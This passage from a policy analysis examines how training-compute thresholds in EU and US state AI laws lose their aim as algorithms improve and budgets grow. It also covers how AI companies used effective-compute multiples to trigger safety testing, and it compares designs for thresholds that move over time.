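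The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that the gap in prediction error measures what matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group at MIT, show that the answer depends on the measure. Any score with a maximum must converge eventually, because both developers approach the same limit. Many useful measures have no maximum. Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model fails at each one with probability ε. The longest task it has an even chance of completing is then

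n ≈ 0.69 / ε

A model that fails at 1 per cent of steps can manage tasks of about 69 steps, while one that fails at 0.1 per cent can manage tasks ten times as long, about 690 steps. On a test of single steps, they score 99 and 99.9 per cent and look almost equal. If error falls with compute according to the scaling law, the leader's advantage in task length keeps growing.

When two developers' compute grows at different exponential rates, the gap between them on a measure without a maximum closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, subject to some mild conditions. The logarithms of their compute approach a constant ratio, so their values of log(log C) approach a constant difference. Task length grows far faster than log(log C), so the gap in task length would not close.

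The available data don't settle which pattern is more common. Gundlach and colleagues found rapid convergence when they compared the best models overall with those that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, and the gap appeared to be constant or even growing. They also doubt that their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which teach abilities beyond predicting human text. The best models have continued to improve, and Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But much of that gain came from better methods, so it is only indirect evidence about the returns to compute.

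For some dangers, the disagreement about leaders hardly matters. If a fixed level of ability is enough to reproduce a known software vulnerability or guide a novice through a step in making a weapon, the same harm becomes possible once a follower reaches that level, however far ahead the leader is by then. Pilz and colleagues and the MIT group both predict that followers will reach it, so limits on a rival's compute delay such an ability rather than prevent it. Fogelson and colleagues add that keeping methods secret could slow followers but would not stop them as long as some progress is shared.

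The leader's advantage still matters where attackers and defenders compete directly. An attacker who wants to hit many targets quickly or adapt to a defender's response benefits from every further improvement in models, and so does the defender. This makes the optimistic case stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, provided defenders have access to the better models and act on what they find.

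Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded company could extend this "governance window" by investing more. In the earlier example, a tenfold larger budget would extend the company's lead over the same follower by 10 to 19 months. This would be expensive and would also make the company more powerful.

### How long the interval is now

Open-weight models are a practical way to measure the interval, because anyone can run them without the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, it took the leading open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model could therefore count as caught up while its estimated score was still lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher,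 the lag rose to six months.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, so the time taken to match an older model is a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is.

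In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured cyber abilities directly. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on complete attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The networks had no active defenders. AISI puts less weight on this comparison because it used only a few networks.

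AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its range of 4 to 7 months suggests that the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests. The two organisations use different tests, and neither result shows that open models will soon match the jump AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

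Defenders can repair many software flaws in half a year if they start immediately. That is a short time for legislation. In Illinois, for example, the duty to publish safety frameworks begins about 18 months after the governor signed the law. All these lags start on the release date, so companies and governments can gain some time by testing models before release.

None of these figures measures how much less compute the followers used. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Meta used 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, by the estimate given earlier, which is about twice Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The capability became openly available because a rich company paid to train another model at that level and released it for free.

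More recent open models appear to have used less training compute. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. That is about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, and Kimi K2.5 scored only about 2 points lower. Even if catch-up progress cut the compute needed 20-fold a year, it would explain only a fourfold reduction in that time. Errors in the compute estimates, tuning to public benchmarks and the small difference in scores could account for the rest.

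In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. The chip's owner can use such a model privately but could not have trained it. Even a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy one H100 for nearly 80 years at the speed assumed earlier. The owner therefore depends on a developer with a data centre to train and publish the model, and a rule on training can still cover that developer if its threshold is low enough.

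## How a fixed threshold loses its aim

As the technology changes, a threshold fixed in law can miss models that lawmakers wanted to cover (under-inclusion) or cover models they had no interest in (over-inclusion). These failures have different causes, though critics often treat them as one problem, that thresholds go out of date. Under-inclusion grows because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Over-inclusion grows because budgets rise and chips get cheaper, so ordinary developers can afford training runs that once only the leaders could.

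Both errors can affect one threshold at once. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, just above the European threshold. DeepSeek-R1 came out 11 months later and was a much stronger model, but based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, its training used less than half the threshold amount of compute. A regulator who relied only on training compute would examine Mistral Large but not R1.

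### How long a capability stays above the threshold

Suppose that a developer first reaches a capability with C operations, and that C is above the threshold T. Catch-up progress at a yearly factor g cuts the requirement to C / gᵗ after t years, so under-inclusion begins when

C / gᵗ = T

t = ln(C / T) / ln g

If a capability is first reached at 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁵, C / T is 10. At 3x a year, t is 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. The last column of the table uses the American threshold of 10²⁶ and a capability first reached at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

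| Catch-up progress per year (g) | From 10²⁶ down to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 5 × 10²⁶ down to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 18 months |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 8 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 6 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 5 months |

If g is between 5x and 20x a year, the range that seemed reasonable on the evidence, the time in the European example is 9 to 17 months. Even if g is only 3x a year, a developer could match Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by about the start of 2027. That is a year before the Illinois duty to publish safety frameworks begins.

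It may have happened much sooner. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 within a month using less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put one of the leading models of 2025 outside the definition of a frontier model in all three states. Kimi K2.5 then came close to GPT-5 using less compute than the European threshold. Both cases illustrate what under-inclusion would look like, but the compute figures are too uncertain to prove that it occurred.

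Because t depends on the logarithm of C / T, each tenfold reduction in the initial threshold adds the same amount to t, which is only one year if g is 10. If C is below T, t is negative, meaning that the threshold never covered the capability. C is also just the compute that the first developer used. If that developer used more than it needed, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 3, a more efficient competitor can get below the threshold in less than t years.

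However, t is only the earliest date at which a developer with good methods could build the capability below the threshold. It may happen later, because a company that can afford more compute will often use it to build a better model instead. Heavier inference can make that date earlier, since a user can make up for some of the missing training by running the model for longer.

### The number of models above the threshold

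Over-inclusion is harder to put into a formula, because it depends on how many developers there are and how much each of them spends. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above several thresholds up to the end of 2028. They start with the total compute available for AI and work down to individual models:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed outside forecast, and 6.3, the historical growth in training compute, with three times as much weight on the 3.4.
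2. Training for released models takes 40 per cent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Inference, experiments and other work take the rest.
3. The largest training run of the year usually takes between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.
4. Models within a factor of 10 of the largest run share about 90 per cent of the training compute, models in the next size class down share about 9 per cent, and so on. Roughly this pattern held in the data from 2017 to 2023.
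5. A program draws models at random from each size class until they have used up its compute, and then counts the models above each threshold.

Kumar and Manning ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The result depends strongly on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. A share of half leaves room for at most two runs of that size, while a share of 5 per cent leaves room for twenty.

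The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, 22 models cross the European threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number of models above the American threshold grows proportionally faster and is nearly twelve times as high at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025.

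As a check, Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they had fitted the model to data that included those years and some of the intervals were wide. For AI models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023, for instance, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54.

The medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which only includes models that meet a test such as wide use, high cost or a record score. Models near the frontier usually qualify, but smaller ones often don't. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP and that only 156 of them counted as notable. The median forecast has three models above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end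 of 2028, so a 10²⁵ FLOP model will then be about as far behind the leaders as a 10²³ FLOP model was in 2025. If the database misses a similar share of models then, the true number above the European threshold would be over 300.

The number of models also differs from the number of legal cases. Some Chinese models will never go on sale in Europe, and it is unclear whether the European rules cover video generators. Companies that modify existing models could add cases, as could new variants of one model if regulators treat them separately.

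Epoch AI's own forecast for the near future is close to Kumar and Manning's. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with their 24. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80 by that date, and range from 61 to 528 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is little evidence that the database is representative.

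### Counting models whose compute is secret

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP through mid-2025. This is very close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks the true figure for Opus 4 is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so it may be above or below 10²⁶. Grok 4 joined these two models in July 2025.

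Nobody outside the companies can produce a firm number because many leading developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and eight models have no numerical estimate. These include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are on the list because of their performance and the hardware their makers own.

When a developer gives few details, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and uses the curves to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the European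 threshold.

This method also tends to overestimate the compute used by unusually efficient models, because it assumes that a new model is about as efficient as the older ones on the curve. Epoch AI chose fairly efficient models for the comparison to limit the problem, and it doesn't apply the method to reasoning models. The bias still matters for under-inclusion, because when better methods bring a model's compute below a threshold, an estimate from test scores will tend to place it above.

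Secrecy seems to have made large models harder to count since then. A summary of Epoch AI's findings that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the same summary estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Larger runs may well have taken place without anyone publishing enough to estimate their size. According to the briefing on the Illinois law, a handful of models were above 10²⁶ FLOP in the summer of 2026, about halfway through a year in which Kumar and Manning's median rises from 7 to 24. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than expected, or they may have disclosed fewer.

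Regulators have better access than outside researchers because providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the AI Act as amended to July 2026, also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list could replace much of the guesswork about models above the threshold, but it would not help with capable models below it, whose developers don't have to notify the Commission.

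### Which of these models should a threshold catch?

A rising number of models above the threshold strains regulators, who have to read the notifications and assessments, and smaller companies that have to write them. But it doesn't by itself show that the threshold covers too many models. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 will probably be far more capable than GPT-4, which took about twice that in 2023. If GPT-4's abilities justified special duties, the newer model's abilities do too, even if a hundred other models can do the same.

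Whether the newer model belongs under the rules depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. A model several years behind the leaders doesn't fit that definition, so Europe's fixed threshold covers more models that it shouldn't every year. The American state laws target catastrophic risk, and a model capable of causing a catastrophe doesn't become safer when competitors overtake it. Under those laws, covering a growing number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP may be burdensome without being a mistake, but failing to cover dangerous models below 10²⁶ is clearly a gap.

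Heim and Koessler find it hard to say whether a threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would the cost of overseeing many small developers. The choice also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack or an accident. Raising the threshold to reduce the regulator's workload exempts more of the capable models, and lowering it to cover them again also brings in many more ordinary ones.

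### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler think she raises relevant challenges but misjudges what a threshold is for.

She considers the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing. Small models routinely outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, for example, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. She credits better data and training methods, and adds that training compute does not capture improvements made at inference.

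Her examples compare parameters, but the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold gain is still considerable, though both models are well below any threshold for special duties.

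Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency weakens the link only gradually, but some of their evidence supports Hooker. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds very little to the total. On those figures, a developer could train a model well below a threshold and then give it the abilities of one well above it.

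Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so lawmakers can't know whether they have chosen the right number. She finds no justification for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in any of the policies. Heim and Koessler concede that the right level is highly uncertain, but answer that a threshold is only a first filter before testing. The same view appears in the Institute for Law & AI's law journal article on compute thresholds, and Erben and colleagues also expect the Commission to look beyond the compute count.

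Treating the threshold as a first filter deals well with over-inclusion. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, testing can clear it, and the mistake wastes some time and paperwork. It doesn't help with under-inclusion, because a model below the threshold never reaches the testing stage. The first-filter argument therefore helps justify a low threshold but not a high one.

Hooker also objects that the rules didn't specify which operations to count, which left loopholes and encouraged developers to lower the count rather than the risk. Heim and Koessler recommend a standard method, and think the finer details matter little while training runs keep growing fast. The Commission's guidelines have since settled many of these questions for Europe. The largest remaining loophole is probably distillation, where the compute used to train the teacher model doesn't count.

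Her fourth claim is that governments should say which future dangers justify focusing on models above the thresholds, especially when they have so few technical staff. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one, although existing models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data. Heim and Koessler respond that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all, which leaves other laws to deal with present harms. The thresholds now cover more models, so her point about how few met them is out of date, but her worry about staff has become more pressing.

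Hooker argues that a hard-coded number is likely to fail when the relationship it relies on keeps changing. She would replace it with a threshold that adjusts automatically each year and a risk index that combines several measures. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics, so they disagree with Hooker mainly about urgency. On that question, the evidence increasingly supports Hooker. If matching a capability takes a tenth of the compute after 9 to 17 months, a threshold that legislators revisit every few years will be badly out of date most of the time. But the leading developers still train with a great deal of compute, so even an old threshold will usually identify most of them.

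### Designating models below the threshold

Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so it has a remedy for models that the threshold misses, which the three American states lack. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

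It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used this power. No confirmed designation of a model below the threshold had come to light by early October 2026, though the published text of Article 52 describes only the power and not its use. Designation does not appear to have been a priority. In February 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that, according to an internal document, the Commission had moved the criteria for designation down its list of work for the year.

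The Commission can build on work its Joint Research Centre coordinated between September 2024 and June 2025, in which outside experts developed methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, gained its powers only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including some to developers about safety, security and independent testing.

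Such requests could help the Commission find candidates for designation, because they can go to any provider of a general-purpose model, including those below 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, this gives Europe a second, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. By the same formula, if the compute needed for a capability first reached at 10²⁶ FLOP fell 10x a year, it would reach 10²⁵ after one year and 10²³ after three. The Commission would have those two further years in which the model's developer already had legal duties to it, but it would have to test and designate the model within that time.

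## Effective compute as a unit of measurement

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The same number of operations would produce a much stronger model today, but a threshold in plain FLOP treats the two models alike. Effective compute corrects for this by adding the improvement in methods to the count:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

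Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods nine times as efficient as those of the reference date:

2 × 10²⁶ × 9 = 1.8 × 10²⁷ reference FLOP

A developer using only the old methods would need 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations to reach the same capability. No chip performs the extra operations, so an inspector visiting the data centre could not detect them.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary safety commitments, gives rough estimates of annual growth from 2018 to 2024. Frontier training compute grew 4.2-fold, algorithmic efficiency added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after pre-training added another factor of 3, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate. The combined growth is about 35-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for only 40 per cent of that growth, and it is the only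 part that a FLOP threshold measures.

### Estimating the multiplier

A developer can estimate effective compute from a scaling curve:

1. Train a series of models of different sizes with the reference methods, and measure each one's prediction error on a fixed set of text.
2. Fit a curve of error against training compute.
3. Measure the new model's error on the same text.
4. Find the amount of compute at which the reference curve reaches that error. This is the new model's effective compute, and dividing it by the physical compute gives the multiplier.

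If error above the irreducible minimum falls in proportion to C^(−α), the last step becomes

multiplier = (reference error / new error)^(1/α)

where both errors are for the same physical compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for small modern Transformers. With that value, cutting the error by 18.5 per cent gives a multiplier of 9. With the α of 0.155 that the same group used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, an identical improvement gives only 3.7. The developer also has to extend the reference curve to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far beyond any model that anyone has trained with the old methods, so there is no direct way to find out which exponent is right at that scale.

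Benchmark scores offer a second route, which starts from what the finished model can do. Solving the 2025 equation of Ho and his colleagues for compute, with the quality of methods, b, held at its value on the reference date, gives

log₁₀(effective compute) = (capability score − b) / k

A combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is therefore already a kind of effective-compute scale, but converting points to effective compute requires a factor k, the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. This factor is uncertain because it depends on how fast efficiency grows. The top score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, while frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and k is about 8 points. The 8-point gap between open and closed models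 in early 2026 would then represent a ninefold difference in effective compute. The same gap would represent about a fourfold difference if efficiency grows 2x a year, the low end of Ho's range, and a 23-fold difference if it grows 50x, the high end.

Anyone who can test a model can calculate its benchmark score without knowing how much compute the developer used. The score also reflects gains from post-training, which prediction error mostly misses. But it is only available once the model exists, and a developer can raise it by training for the benchmarks.

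### Triggers in company safety frameworks

In practice, effective compute has been used mainly inside AI companies, to decide when a model has changed enough to justify another round of tests for dangerous abilities. Companies need a rule for this because serious tests take time and may require fine-tuning the model first.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in technique, and planned to track it through measures such as prediction error.

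Anthropic also aimed for a 6x safety buffer, meaning that its tests would give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would need stronger safeguards. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds of the critical amount.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a tighter interval. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The framework did not define effective compute, and because it listed breakthroughs separately, it was unclear whether they were supposed to count toward the doubling.

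In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set the widest testing interval, at every 6x increase in effective compute, and also called for a test after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, gives the company's safety buffer as at least 6x. A buffer of exactly 6x would leave no margin, because a model that tested just below the warning level could reach the critical level by the next test.

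The third column of the table shows how long the frontier would take to grow by each multiple. The shorter time uses Anthropic's figure of 35x a year, and the longer one uses about 12x, which excludes post-training.

| Company | Original trigger | Time at the frontier's growth rate | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4x | 5 to 7 months | Kept in 2025. By July 2026, regular reports and a judgement that a model is "significantly more capable" |
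| OpenAI | More than 2x | 2 to 3 months | Since April 2025, a list of the kinds of deployment that need testing |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | 6 to 9 months | Uncertain. Version 3.1 adds earlier capability levels that trigger an assessment |

Anthropic found its own scheme hard to follow. In a review published in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The deadline was easy to check, but Anthropic could not tell whether it had the buffer it had promised.

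The version of the policy that took effect that month dropped the 6x buffer and extended the three-month deadline to six months, because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. The 2025 version kept the 4x trigger but defined it more fully. A K-fold increase meant an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to the improvement from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of data, such as code and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

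The 2025 policy also used effective compute to restrict training. If a model required stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until that security was in place.

OpenAI was the first to drop its effective-compute multiple. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI uses them, and to major changes in how people can use an existing model. It also covers updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, which lets it release better models more often. It therefore runs automated tests for each release, followed by deeper studies where necessary. A rule tied to growth in training would be poorly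 suited to models that improve this way.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not define "significantly" by a multiple, and the 4x trigger appears only in its list of past changes.

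It is harder to tell whether Google DeepMind still uses its 6x rule. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, the company now assesses some risks at "Tracked Capability Levels", before a model reaches a critical level. The company could use these levels alongside a compute interval, so their introduction does not mean that it has abandoned the rule.

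Anthropic still uses the idea of effective compute, but to describe how fast AI is improving. Its 2025 policy called for its strictest safeguards against research automation if a year's growth in effective compute matched two average years, or 35² ≈ 1,000x. The 2026 version instead uses double the rate of progress in overall capabilities. In its example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined 9x, or 81x at double the rate. Doubling the rate squares the yearly factor, so it also squares any error in measuring that factor. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

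### Where a single number fails

A new method rarely improves every ability equally. Suppose a model's gain over its predecessor is equivalent to 16 times more compute in programming but only twice as much in biology. If a developer gives the two gains equal weight and averages them on a logarithmic scale, the result is 5.7x, which would have required new tests under Anthropic's 4x rule. If programming gets a weight of only 20 per cent, the result is 3x, and the rule would not have required them. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI avoided this problem when assigning risk levels by judging each type of risk separately, reasoning that abilities in different domains may not improve at the same rate.

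Efficiency multipliers also depend on model size, because some gains, such as those from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, appear only in large models. A multiplier measured in small experiments can therefore be wrong for the full training run, and any multiplier means little unless the developer states the scale at which it applies.

Post-training was the largest gap in Anthropic's trigger for new tests. The 2025 policy measured effective compute during pre-training but tracked later improvements by calendar time, since Anthropic had no metric for them. Yet the same document's estimate of 35x annual growth includes a factor of 3 for those improvements. If training an existing model to reason at length made it perform as if it had ten times the training compute, the improvement would be well beyond the 4x threshold, but a measurement taken during pre-training would not detect it. Only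 the six-month limit or a decision by the company's responsible officer would lead to new tests.

Tools and long runs of inference make effective compute even harder to measure, because the same trained model can perform at different levels. A benchmark-based estimate has to fix the tools and the number of tokens the model may use. A developer who tests with few tools or tokens will report less effective compute than a determined user could get from the model.

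For distilled models, the two ways of estimating effective compute can give very different results. Multiplying the student's own training compute by the usual efficiency gain leaves out what it learned from its teacher. Measuring the student's performance includes the teacher's contribution, but the result depends on the test. For example, the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o in a mathematics competition but not on one programming test, so its effective compute is greater than GPT-4o's by the first measure and smaller by the second. OpenAI's 2025 rule for distilled models is to look for unexpected gains in capability, which handles this case better than any multiplier would.

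### Who can check the multiplier?

Outsiders can check a count of physical operations, but the multiplier depends on information that only the developer has, such as the reference training recipe, the data, the results of small experiments and the choice of curve. Developers treat much of this as a trade secret, and those near a legal threshold have reason to prefer a low figure.

Developers would not have to lie to get a favorable multiplier. Suppose a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a law has a threshold of 10²⁶ reference FLOP. With a multiplier of 9, the model's effective compute is 1.8 × 10²⁶ and the law applies, but with a multiplier of 3.7, it is 7.4 × 10²⁵ and the law does not apply. The earlier calculation produced both multipliers from the same improvement in prediction error, using two published exponents, so a court would have difficulty finding either choice dishonest.

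A regulator could reduce this freedom by publishing its own reference curve and test data, or by sending auditors to repeat the developer's small experiments. Neither step would show how the old methods perform at 10²⁷ FLOP. The regulator could instead use benchmark scores, which outsiders can reproduce, but it would have to wait for the finished model. Regulators can estimate physical compute early and verify it, but with effective compute they have to choose between an early figure and an independent one.

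### The case for a rough correction

The best defence of effective compute is that counting plain FLOP also assumes an efficiency multiplier, fixed at 1. If methods improve fivefold a year, that assumption understates the multiplier by a factor of 25 after two years. A developer who wrongly assumes tenfold annual progress would overstate it by a factor of only 4 over the same period.

In general, a correction gives a smaller error than no correction as long as the assumed yearly gain is less than the square of the true one. Assuming 10x therefore helps if the true rate is above about 3.2x. The true rate is probably that high for catch-up progress, for which 5x to 20x seemed a reasonable range. The standard estimate of 3x for language models is just below that threshold, and Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57x is well below it.

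Inside a company, the correction can be much rougher and still be useful. An internal trigger compares a new model with the last one the company tested:

(new compute × new multiplier) / (old compute × old multiplier) ≥ 4

The reference date cancels out, and so does any error that affects both multipliers equally. The company has the data it needs, and a mistake mainly changes the date of the next tests. At the growth rates in the table, a twofold error would move that date by two or three months, and a calendar deadline limits any delay. A legal threshold has none of these advantages, because it compares different companies against a fixed number and determines which of them must comply.

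OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, but its internal Preparedness Framework does not.

The companies' experience supports using effective compute internally, but only as one trigger among several. Anthropic and OpenAI had better information about their own models than any regulator will have, and both still moved to rules based on capability and release type. Those rules can cover reasoning and distillation, which the old multiples handled poorly, but they also leave more to the companies' judgement. An auditor with access to a company's records could show that it had broken a promise to test at 4x, but would have no number to check against a standard like "significantly more capable".

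## Thresholds that move over time

Legislators can write a compute threshold that changes with the technology, but they first have to decide what it should track. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and growing training runs are a reason to raise it. Four designs handle this differently:

- Under a scheduled review, a regulator reconsiders the figure at fixed intervals and uses its judgement.
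- A capability-indexed threshold falls over time, so that it keeps matching one fixed level of capability.
- A frontier-relative threshold rises with the largest training runs. It can be a fraction of the biggest run or a rank, such as the 15 largest.
- A threshold tied to open-weight models exempts any model that is no more powerful than one that people can already download.

### Two aims that conflict

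Suppose a capability-indexed and a frontier-relative threshold both start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. After t years, the two thresholds are

frontier-relative = 10²⁵ × 5ᵗ

capability-indexed = 10²⁵ / 3ᵗ

| Years | Frontier-relative | Capability-indexed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 |
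| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 225 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3,375 |

After two years, a new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is well above the capability-indexed threshold and well below the other one. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the capability-indexed threshold falls to 10²³ FLOP over the same period, and the other threshold is then 2,500 times higher.

Erben and colleagues say the choice of threshold depends on the regulator's main goal. A frontier-relative threshold suits a regulator that wants to examine new abilities when they first appear, so that it can warn others and work out which safeguards are needed. If the regulator instead wants safeguards on every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, whoever built it, the threshold has to fall as the ability requires less compute.

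A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a poor compromise between the two. After two years in this example, it is 25 times too low for the first purpose and 9 times too high for the second.

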